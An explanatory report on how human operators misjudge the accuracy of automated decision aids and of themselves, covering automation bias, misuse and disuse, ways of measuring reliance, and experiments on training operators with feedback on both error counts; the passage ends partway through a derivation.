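# Training operators with feedback on their own accuracy and the machine's

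## Why do operators misjudge both the machine and themselves?

An automated aid is a system that detects, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the decision to a person, usually called the operator. Examples include engine-warning displays in cockpits, alarm panels in power stations and programs that grade X-rays. The operator must repeatedly decide whether to go along with the aid. To decide well, operators need to know roughly how often the aid is right and how often they would be right without it, but people often misjudge both. One proposed remedy is performance feedback, in which operators practise on cases whose answers the trainer knows. They learn after each case whether they and the aid were right, or see a running total of how often each was right.

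According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), people's over-reliance on automated systems has caused harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

### What goes wrong, and the names for it

Psychologists distinguish reliance, what operators do with an aid's output, from trust, what they report feeling about it. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, define both by results. Misuse is relying on the aid when one's own judgement would do better, and disuse is ignoring the aid when relying on it would do better. A radiologist who reads a certain kind of scan better than the software does, but accepts the software's reading,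 is misusing it. A control-room operator who dismisses a reliable alarm and follows a less accurate hunch is an example of disuse.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, because designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, an alarm that catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly on 1% of normal checks will produce about a hundred false alarms for every true one.

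Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer and selected the first beacon listed. That beacon was at Bogotá, behind them, and the aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain. Complacency is checking an automated function less than its reliability warrants, as when a plant operator stops looking at the gauges because the automatic monitor has run all week without trouble. The two overlap. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, traces both largely to attention and finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

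Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a gauge goes into the red but nobody in the control room reacts because no alarm sounded. A commission error is following wrong advice from the aid, such as shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simple simulator. They kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the monitor could fail, but said that the gauges and the map never would. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students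 with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the monitor gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Over the full 100 events, though, the group with the monitor still did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

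Pilots do the same. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other fire indicators. The same pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

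The review *Augmentation or erosion* highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures show that expertise gives only partial protection, but they do not carry over directly to a hospital, because the product was fictional and its suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images.

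Explicit instructions can reduce commission errors, so the 2010 review's conclusion that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" is too strong for that kind of error. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka's team told one group about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. That group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with the usual briefing, but it did not make fewer omission errors.

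### Two estimates, each with its own bias

Trainers need an account that covers both misuse and disuse, since correcting one may cause the other. Dzindolet and colleagues offered such a framework in 2001 and restated it for NATO in 2003. In their framework, the operator compares the perceived reliability of the aid (trust in the aid) with the perceived reliability of working by hand (trust in self), and tends to rely on the aid if it seems more reliable.

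Some notation, which is not theirs, makes the consequences easier to see. Let *a* be the aid's true accuracy and *s* the operator's own. The operator knows neither and has only the estimates *a* + *e* and *s* + *f*, where *e* and *f* are errors. The operator relies on the aid when

*a* + *e* > *s* + *f*, or equivalently *a* − *s* > *f* − *e*.

Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%. If the operator thinks the aid is right 85% of the time and he is right 88% of the time, he will overrule it and be wrong more often as a result. He underrates the aid by only 5 points and overrates himself by only 8, but together these errors exceed the real gap of 10 points. If he had overrated both by the same amount, he would still have favored the aid. Making the aid more accurate also won't change his decisions until he rates it above himself.

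Some independent evidence supports the idea that people compare the machine with themselves. In experiments from the early 1990s, which Dzindolet and colleagues cite, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant whose subsystems they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Their choices corresponded to how they rated the automation relative to themselves. But they rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a subsystem had failed, so they did not keep updating whatever comparison they made.

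A weakness of the framework is that it can explain away awkward results rather easily. Some researchers have found that people rely more on more reliable machines, but others have not. In one monitoring experiment, students over-relied on automation whether its accuracy was a constant 87.5% or a constant 56.25%. Dzindolet and colleagues answer that reliability matters only if it leads operators to think the aid is more accurate than they are. That may well be so, but without a record of what the students believed, the same answer would fit any outcome.

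Dzindolet's team directly measured how accurate people expect a machine to be. Before a task of 200 pictures, the team told some students they would see the verdicts of a computer routine and others they would see those of the previous participant. Both groups heard that their aid was not perfect. On average, students expected 14.19 errors from the computer and 46.17 from the person, which is roughly 93% correct against 77%. The researchers call this the bias toward automation. It is a belief about accuracy held before any experience with the aid, unlike the similarly named automation bias, which is a way of handling information.

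It is unclear how general this optimism is, since earlier researchers had reported that people start out with negative expectations of automation. Experience can also push the estimate too low. After their session, Skitka's students put the monitor's accuracy at about 81%, when it was 94%. The two results come from different people doing different tasks, so they do not show that optimism turns into disappointment with experience. They do suggest that neither first impressions nor an hour of unguided practice reliably produces an accurate estimate.

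Dzindolet and colleagues rely on social psychology to explain how operators judge themselves. People exaggerate their contribution to a group's work, overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time, and take too much credit when things turn out well. The researchers infer from these self-serving biases that operators will overrate their own skill at the task. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence comes from negotiation and group work, with no measurement of operators at a console. The expectation study doesn't provide that evidence either, since it asked students about another person's errors and not their own.

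Overrating the machine leads to misuse, while overrating oneself leads to disuse, and the framework does not predict which will be more common in a given job. In the group's experiments, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Misuse was more common when they saw the aid's answer before making their decision, and disuse was more common when they saw it afterward.

### Appraisal errors and intent errors

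Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three errors that can lead an operator to choose badly between the automated and the manual route. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise that there is a choice. In an appraisal error, the operator misestimates how well one or both routes would do. In an action error, which they call an intent error in later work, the operator knows which route is likely to do worse and picks it anyway.

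Dzindolet and colleagues suggest two motives for doing the job oneself. It gives a feeling of control, even where the control is an illusion, and some people feel morally obliged to rely on their own performance. One student, choosing whether a reward should depend on the aid's decisions or the student's own, wrote that using their own decisions "seems more 'fair' to me".

The distinction matters for training because performance feedback can replace an operator's wrong estimate of the aid's accuracy, or of their own, with a count. An operator who makes an intent error already knows which of the two is more accurate, so a more exact count gives them no new reason to choose differently. Something else would have to change, perhaps the rewards or the operator's sense of what the job is.

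An operator who ignores a better aid may believe it is worse, or may simply prefer to decide in person. It is hard to tell which from behaviour alone, so the trainer has to ask operators how accurate they think they and the aid are, as well as watch their choices. An operator who has just seen that the aid made fewer errors may still think, sometimes correctly, that the next case is unlike those counted. That is also a judgement about accuracy, and if it is wrong, an overall total will not correct it.

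### Causes outside the comparison

The framework includes several causes of misuse that have little to do with estimates of accuracy. Accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out. People also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility, and they may treat a machine as someone who shares it. Workload also contributes. In a follow-up to the monitoring experiment above, students over-relied on the automation only when they had two manual tasks to do at the same time. High stakes should reduce misuse. Dzindolet and colleagues speculated that it might not exist in combat, citing Gulf War soldiers who had switched off their automated systems. In 2003, however, Patriot missile crews shot down allied aircraft that their system had wrongly classed as missiles.

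The students in Skitka's study show how much these other causes can matter. On average they underrated the monitor, and they knew that the gauges were always right, yet they followed most of the monitor's wrong instructions. Those who agreed that the monitor had let them offload responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), but they filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so the correlation doesn't show which came first. An accurate count of the monitor's errors would have raised these students' opinion of it, and might have made them check it even less.

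### The same bias with current AI tools

Most of this work predates modern AI, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by more than 100 experts, that automation bias persists with the new tools. They cite evidence from AI-assisted decision-making, including medical diagnosis, and note that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The first result fits the effort-saving account of misuse, and the second fits the idea that people act on what they already believe about the machine.

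Bengio and colleagues are cautious about remedies. They mention helping users form accurate expectations of a system, which matters most early on because first interactions strongly shape later behaviour. Making users think deliberately can counteract mental shortcuts such as settling on the first suggestion. Other proposals are to hold people more accountable for their decisions, teach them how to use AI well, and run "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff rely on AI too much. How useful any of these is depends heavily on the setting, and a rule that forces people to work without the tool also deprives them of its benefits. The proposals address what users know about the system and how carefully they think, but none involves showing users their own error rate, which is the other half of the comparison that Dzindolet and colleagues describe.

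## What must an operator know to rely on the machine at the right moments?

The framework of Dzindolet and colleagues compares one number for the aid with one number for the operator. But an aid that reads daylight images well may read night images badly, and operators have weak spots too, often different ones. Operators therefore need to know the aid's situational accuracy and their own, meaning how often each is right in a given kind of case. In each kind of case, they should rely on whichever is more likely to be right.

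*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal decision-maker who looks at the case, the human answer and the AI's answer, and follows whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. A working operator needs kinds of case that are recognisable at the time, such as "images with a lot of clutter" rather than "images the aid gets wrong".

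### Two scenes with the same overall score

Suppose an operator and an aid both search images for vehicles. In clear scenes, which make up 80% of the images, the aid is right 95% of the time and the operator 90%. In cluttered scenes, the other 20%, the aid is right 60% of the time and the operator 80%. Overall accuracy works out as follows:

- always following the aid: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88
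- always following the operator: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.88
- following the aid in clear scenes and the operator in cluttered ones: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92

Telling the operator both overall totals would be accurate but would not help them decide when to rely on the machine. Making that choice according to the scene cuts errors by a third, from 120 per 1,000 images to 80.

The table gives details for 1,000 images. It assumes that answers are yes or no and that, within each kind of scene, the aid and the operator make mistakes independently.

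| | Clear scenes | Cluttered scenes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 684 | 96 | 780 |
| Only the aid right | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Only the operator right | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The operator and the machine disagree on 200 images, and each is right on 100 of them. Any policy that ignores the scene, including tossing a coin, gets 100 of those 200 right on average. Choosing between them by scene gets 76 + 64 = 140 right.

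This operator needs what Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, call "specificity". Trust has functional specificity if it matches the abilities of a machine's particular functions and modes, and temporal specificity if it changes as those abilities change over time or between situations. An operator who thinks the aid is right 88% of the time in every scene is correct about its overall accuracy, but that trust has no specificity.

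Knowing when the machine is more accurate than the operator sometimes helps very little. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better than the people that choosing case by case would hardly have beaten always following the AI. In work like that, an operator needs to know little more than which of the two is more accurate overall. Teaching operators when to rely on the machine makes sense only if each is better in some cases, and a trainer can check that before designing a course.

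### When one kind of error costs more

Accuracy gives all errors the same weight, but a missed threat usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain a threat. The aid misses 5 threats and raises 90 false alarms, while the operator misses 20 and raises 45. The operator makes fewer errors (65 against 95). But if a miss does as much harm as ten false alarms, the aid's errors do as much harm as 140 false alarms and the operator's as much as 245, so the operator should rely on the aid. The two do equal harm when a miss is as bad as three false alarms.

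The same costs determine how much evidence an operator should want before reporting a threat. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. If only errors carry a cost, it reduces to reporting a threat whenever its probability exceeds

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

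If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Operators therefore need to know their own and the machine's miss and false-alarm rates in each kind of case, rather than a single percentage for each.

### Why ordinary experience teaches this slowly

Fifty practice images drawn at random from the job will contain about ten cluttered ones. The standard error of the difference between the two scores on those ten, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

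√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 10 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 10) = 0.20.

With ten cluttered images per trainee, the standard error is 20 points, as large as the true gap between operator and aid. About 22% of trainees would see the aid do at least as well as they did, and some would conclude that they should follow it on such images. Cutting the standard error to 5 points takes (0.24 + 0.16) ÷ 0.05² = 160 cluttered images, or 800 images in all if one in five is cluttered. Fewer are enough if the aid and the operator tend to fail on the same images, since some of the chance variation then cancels out. If night-time clutter differs from daytime clutter, each category needs about 160 images.

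Rare faults are even harder to learn about. An operator who handles 500 cases has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never meeting a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases. Under a common rule of thumb, which Peh and colleagues apply to test design, *n* cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Five hundred clean cases are therefore compatible with six faults per 1,000, and ruling out a rate above one per 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean cases. This is one reason trainers use seeded failures, which are errors by the aid that they deliberately include in a practice session.

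All of this assumes that the operator learns the right answer every time and keeps a perfect tally. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an aid's help. After each ship, the students saw the right answer, their own and the aid's, and estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be right. On average, their estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it, never quite reached it, and swung with the latest outcome.

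The model that fitted best overall has two running estimates of the aid's accuracy, a slow one and a fast one. After each case, both change by the same formula:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. With a slow rate of 0.03, typical of several of the groups, one error by the aid lowers an estimate of 90% to about 87%. With a fast rate of 0.35, it lowers the estimate to below 59%. The model uses the slow estimate until the two differ by more than a set amount, and then switches to the fast one. Even the slow estimate never settles, because old cases keep fading from it. At a rate of 0.03, it stays about as noisy as a plain average of 66 cases, however long the practice lasts. If people learn about cluttered scenes in the same way, 160 of them will not give an operator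 the precision that a written tally would.

For some students, the model that fit best assumed no learning. Depending on the condition, they made up between 7% and 47% of the students for whom one model fit clearly better than the others. The highest figure is less worrying because that group had been told at the start that the aid was 90% reliable, which was true for three quarters of the session.

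Those students had only one accuracy to track at a time. In real work, easy and hard cases arrive mixed together, and that seems to matter. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had students sort shapes with aids of different reliability. An aid's reliability affected the students' performance more when each aid had its own session than when the aids appeared in random order.

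The aid's accuracy may also change without notice, for example after a software update or when a sensor gets dirty. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches while watching for a decline in their aid. For half of them to report a decline within 20 trials, accuracy would have had to fall by about 16 to 18 percentage points, but this is an extrapolation because the experiment tested no fall larger than 10 points. Within 100 trials, a fall of 2.5 to 4.6 points was enough, partly because participants were ready to report a decline. With an aid that started at 75% accuracy, the fitted model gives a typical participant about a 31% chance of having reported a decline when there had been none.

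### Measuring reliance from both sides

To find out whether operators rely on the aid at the right moments, a trainer has to count their errors separately for when the aid is right and when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common, simpler measure called the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. It measures how much people rely on the AI, but not whether they were wise to do so.

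von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out a fuller method that many recent studies share. Participants answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. Two ratios summarise the results:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched. The remainder is under-reliance.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person stood firm. The remainder is over-reliance.

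Cases where the person's first answer matches the aid's advice are excluded, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or thought the same.

Operators need to know both how often they accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because either rate alone can mislead. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment in which people accepted correct advice more often from a more reliable aid but were no better at rejecting its wrong advice. Peh and colleagues add that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards them for suspecting everything, so it must also score how often they leave correct output alone. Averages over all cases can also hide large differences between them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with several AIs missed only 3.9% of their chances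 to be helped, and were misled in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. But when one of the AIs backed a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5% of their chances to be helped.

More seriously, both ratios score a decision by how it turned out. In the table, an operator who follows the two-scene rule perfectly switches to the aid's answer in 76 of the 100 cases where only the aid is right, and keeps their own in 64 of the 100 where only the operator is right. The ratios therefore show 24% under-reliance and 36% over-reliance, although nobody who knew only the scene could do better. A trainer who aimed for 100% on both would be asking operators to know in advance who was right in each case. The ratios also give the same weight to a case where the operator and the aid were almost equally likely to be right as to one where one of them was far more likely to be right.

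Guo and colleagues propose measuring lost payoff instead, divided into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the two-scene example, the ideal operator follows the aid in all the clear cases, which make up 112 of the 200 disagreements. An operator who also follows it 112 times but picks the cases at random has no reliance loss, yet scores 88% instead of 92%, and the whole shortfall is discrimination loss.

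In one study of law-school admission questions, with an AI about as accurate as the participants, the original researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more. The main benchmark in this analysis comes close to hindsight, which inflates this second loss (discrimination loss), though Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. If they are right, teaching those participants to trust the AI less across the board would have improved their performance very little.

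### Hard cases and the need for an unaided group

Images that the aid misreads are often hard for people too. Suppose operators using the aid get 40% of those images wrong, and similar operators working without it get 30% of the same images wrong. Over-reliance on the aid then accounts for only 10 of the 40 percentage points, and the difficulty of the images accounts for the rest. Separating the two requires an unaided group.

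Many studies have this problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten of them used a scheme that counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Researchers also often did not account for task difficulty. In 20 of the 22 studies, though, participants answered alone first, which gives each person their own baseline.

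Asking people for an answer before they see the aid's doesn't fully replace a separate unaided group. Dzindolet's group saw more disuse when people saw the aid's answer after making their own decision, so asking for an answer first may itself increase disuse. Von Felten and colleagues also observed that repeated use of an AI can influence the answers people give before seeing its advice. An unaided group, or a block of unaided trials, avoids the first problem, and a group that has never used the aid avoids both. In Skitka's simulator experiment, such a group missed almost none of the events that the monitor failed to announce, so difficulty explains very little of the omission errors among students with the monitor.

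### When combining beats choosing

When the operator and the aid give only yes-or-no answers and all errors are equally serious, as in the two-scene table, the best strategy is to rely on whichever is more accurate in each kind of scene. The two can do better together if both also indicate how strong their evidence is and their mistakes are at least partly independent. An operator who is certain can then overrule an aid whose evidence is weak, even in a kind of scene where the aid is usually better.

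Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how much of this gain people achieve. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. They knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and in two of the three experiments it also showed a rating of its own evidence. The researchers measured skill by *d*′, a score on which 0 is guessing and 5 is nearly perfect. The best possible combination of two independent judges has

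*d*′(team) = √(*d*′(operator)² + *d*′(aid)²).

The participants alone had a *d*′ of about 2 (84% correct), and the aid had a *d*′ of 3. Ideal weighting of their own judgments and the aid's would give about 3.6, or roughly 96% correct. With the aid, the participants reached about 90%, less than they would have scored by always copying it. In the third experiment, the shortfall against copying was about as large as in the second but just missed the researchers' threshold for a credible difference. The strength ratings brought no detectable benefit.

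Combining is therefore demanding, because operators need confidence that tracks their accuracy, which calibration scores measure, and some idea of what the aid's ratings mean. Bartlett and McCarley's participants got little feedback that could teach them either. After each trial they found out whether their final answer was correct, and in the third experiment they also saw a running total of their points, but they never saw their own unaided score next to the aid's.

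## Does showing operators both error counts change what they rely on?

Unlike Bartlett and McCarley's participants, students in a series of experiments linked to the US Army Research Laboratory saw how many errors they and an aid had each made. They then chose whose answers should count towards a reward. Seeing both counts made students more willing to rely on a better aid, but many still refused.

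### The soldier-detection task

Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. About half the slides contained one soldier, sometimes easy to see and sometimes well camouflaged, and the rest contained nobody. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second. Students then took as long as they liked to say whether a soldier was there, and rated their certainty on a five-point scale. The researchers had told them that missing a soldier was as serious as reporting one who was not there.

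The aid was a "contrast detector", which the researchers described as a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. In one experiment, students saw this result before they answered. They knew that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group.

In other experiments, students saw the detector's verdict on each slide only after they had answered and rated their certainty, so it could not influence their answer. After the last slide, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The researchers then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials. Each student chose whether the coupons would depend on their own answers or the detector's, and explained the choice in writing.

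This choice measures reliance quite cleanly. Neither option takes more effort, so students have no reason to pick the detector to save work. Unlike operators in most jobs, students also can't use the detector for some slides and their own judgment for others, so they only need to compare the two overall error counts.

### Seeing the aid's answer first or last

When the detector's verdict came first, students erred on 27% of the slides where it was wrong and 13% of the slides where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues call the first kind of error misuse and the second disuse. They found more misuse than disuse whether the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

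Misuse can occur at a higher rate and still cause fewer errors, because a good aid is seldom wrong. Suppose the same two rates apply to 200 slides and a detector that is right 90% of the time. Students would make about 5 errors on the 20 slides it got wrong and about 23 on the 180 it got right. With a detector that is right 60% of the time, they would make about 22 and 16. The two kinds of error would be equally common if the detector were right about 68% of the time. These figures are rough because the rates combine all three groups and the researchers estimated them from signal detection curves instead of counting mistakes. Still, they suggest that students with the best detector made more errors by ignoring it than by following it.

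The 27% also overstates misuse to some degree, since slides that fool the detector are probably hard for students too.

When the detector's verdict came last, the students underused it. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% chose to have the coupons depend on their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, cited in the Army report, 67% of students refused to use an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

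Refusing the aid cost students very little. A student who made 40 errors in 200 trials could expect $4.00 in coupons from their own answers, compared with $4.50 from an aid that made half as many errors. Students might well give up 50 cents for the satisfaction of being paid for their own work, but they might choose differently if lives depended on the answer.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to automation bias, since the detector's verdict can replace a student's own search of the picture only if it arrives early. The evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because the experiments differed in more than the order of the answers. The researchers measured errors on each slide when the detector answered first, but measured a single choice at the end when it answered last. A student might follow the detector on a slide they barely saw and still prefer to be paid for their own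 answers.

### Feedback and scenario training

If people refuse a better aid because they misjudge its accuracy or their own, showing them both error counts should help. In one of the experiments, 23% of the students gave such a reason for their disuse, writing that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues also describe an experiment from 2000 in which feedback on the detector's superior performance reduced disuse. Students received this feedback after each trial, at the end of the 200 slides, or both.

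In *Automation Usage Decisions*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007) combined feedback on both error counts with scenario training. The feedback addressed appraisal errors, which are wrong estimates of whether the person or the machine is more accurate. The scenario training addressed intent errors, in which a person knowingly chooses the less accurate option. Disuse was 84% with neither intervention, 55% with feedback alone and 29% with both.

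Feedback alone therefore removed about a third of the disuse, and adding scenario training removed nearly half of what remained. This large effect fits the idea that disuse has two causes that need different remedies. We can't tell from the three figures whether scenario training works without feedback. It would probably do little alone, because operators willing to choose the better option still have to know which one it is.

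The true share of intent errors after feedback is probably below 55%, because some of the 55% may not have believed the counts, or may have put the gap down to luck. Luck is a poor explanation for a gap as large as the one in the example above. With 40 errors against 20 in 200 trials, the difference is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is about 3.5 points if the person and the machine make mistakes independently. But students do not calculate standard errors, and a person who thinks "I was only warming up" has made an appraisal error that the feedback failed to correct.

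The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the earlier experiments, 81% and 67% of students refused a better aid after seeing the counts, not far below the 84% who refused without any intervention in 2007. Comparisons between experiments are weak evidence, since the aids, rewards and feedback may all have differed. The comparison within the 2007 experiment is better evidence that feedback helps, but the other results suggest that a trainer should not count on a 29-point drop.

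### Less disuse is not less automation bias

These experiments mainly show that feedback can reduce disuse, not that it reduces automation bias. In the experiments where students chose whose answers would earn coupons, Dzindolet and colleagues showed the machine's verdict last to prevent automation bias, so those experiments could not test whether feedback reduces it.

Feedback might make automation bias worse, since a student who learns that the detector makes half as many errors as they do has a good reason to follow it, even when it is wrong. Overall accuracy still improves if the student would otherwise have relied on their own, less accurate answers. It may not improve for an operator who used to examine the evidence carefully alongside the aid's advice and now follows the advice without doing so.

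Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that feedback after every trial might help with automation bias by making the detector's reliability matter more. In their experiment where the detector's verdict came first, students had learned its reliability early on, but how reliable it was made no difference to the bias. The researchers left the idea for future research.

### Watching the aid fail, and learning why

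How trainers present the aid's record also matters. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students did the soldier-detection task. The students at first considered the detector trustworthy and reliable, but after watching it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

High expectations may explain part of this. Students in the group's earlier study expected a computer to make about 14 errors in 200 slides. A detector that is right 90% of the time makes 20, so even a good one would disappoint them. A mistake is also more striking when the student found the slide easy. Strickland and colleagues found that people's estimates of an aid's accuracy rise and fall with the latest outcome. A running total should reduce this effect because each new error changes it only slightly.

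A trainer could show only the error totals and hide the individual errors, but operators then could not learn what the slides the detector misclassifies have in common.

The team also found that students who knew why the detector might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. For an aid that looks for contrasts, the explanation might be that a shadow or a tree trunk can look like a person. The finding is not very surprising, because students can't learn from such an explanation how often the errors happen. A detector that confuses tree trunks with soldiers may do so once in 200 slides or 50 times. Trainers who explain an aid's mistakes should therefore give the error counts too, or operators who relied on the aid too little may start to rely on it too much.

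### Refusing a machine that one knows to be better

Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human–Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, studied people who had seen the error counts and still chose badly. The researchers suspected that some people treat the machine as a rival, and called this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced against a steam drill.

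All the participants learned how many errors the machine and a human had made. That human was either the participant or someone else. Participants who chose between their own performance and the machine's showed more disuse and less misuse than those who chose between the machine's and another person's.

Both groups had seen error counts, so a lack of information does not explain the difference. Beck and his colleagues concluded that people are less willing to use a machine when they are personally invested in doing the task without it. But people may instead accept a stranger's error count at face value and make excuses for their own, which would be an appraisal error. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to show participants the counts and then ask whom they expected to do better next time.

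The drop in misuse shows that a preference for one's own judgement is not always harmful, because it leads people to reject bad machines as well as good ones. Training that weakened this preference would do harm wherever the operator was more accurate than the machine.

Some students seem to have relied on themselves because they wanted credit only for their own work, whether their aid was a person or a machine. Rivalry with machines may therefore not be the main motive. In one of the experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, some students had a human aid instead of the contrast detector. About 44% of them justified relying on themselves by citing a moral obligation to do so, compared with 17% of those with the detector.

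Some students who kept to their own answers were not making a mistake. Among those who had learned that they and the detector made about the same number of errors, 71% justified relying on themselves by saying, correctly, that they would not earn more by switching. Relying on oneself counts as disuse only when the aid would do better, so an experiment needs a clear gap in accuracy to test for disuse.

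Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse of the aid in their experiments. Their framework gives a reason to doubt this, because it also predicts that people with more at stake will put more effort into doing the task themselves and will sometimes disuse the aid as a result.

Cornelius (2015), in the Appalachian State University thesis *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, varied the reward directly. Participants made simulated combat firing decisions, some with advice from a machine that never made an error and others with no aid. Correct decisions earned 0, 3 or 6 credit points, depending on the group. The number of points made no statistically significant difference to errors or response times. With rewards this small, the experiment cannot show how people behave when the stakes are high, but it does not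 support the idea that modest incentives will fix intent errors.

Participants with the perfect machine made fewer errors, though they still made some. Compared with participants without it, they answered faster when their decision was correct and more slowly when their decision was wrong. Cornelius interprets the results using the distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). On that view, going along with the machine took little thought. The slow wrong decisions suggest that people thought before going against the machine, as one would expect of an intent error. But participants who doubted that the machine was perfect would also have hesitated.

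### Beliefs that do not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined people's estimates of an AI's accuracy. Choices alone do not show whether feedback has changed these estimates. The paper reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated the AI's future correctness from 0 to 100.

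People left their rating unchanged on 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. Biswas and colleagues compared the changes with those of an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Overall, the ratings moved about half as much as the ideal learner's (a slope of 0.49). For only the trials where the rating changed, the slope was 0.95, close to the ideal. People mostly made no adjustment and occasionally made a fairly large one, rather than making a small one each time. The second slope somewhat overstates how closely they matched the ideal learner, because it leaves out every trial where they should have changed their rating and did not.

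Keeping the same rating is sometimes reasonable. The ideal learner starts with an estimate *p* and gives it the weight of *S* earlier cases. After *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, the estimate becomes

(*S* × *p* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*).

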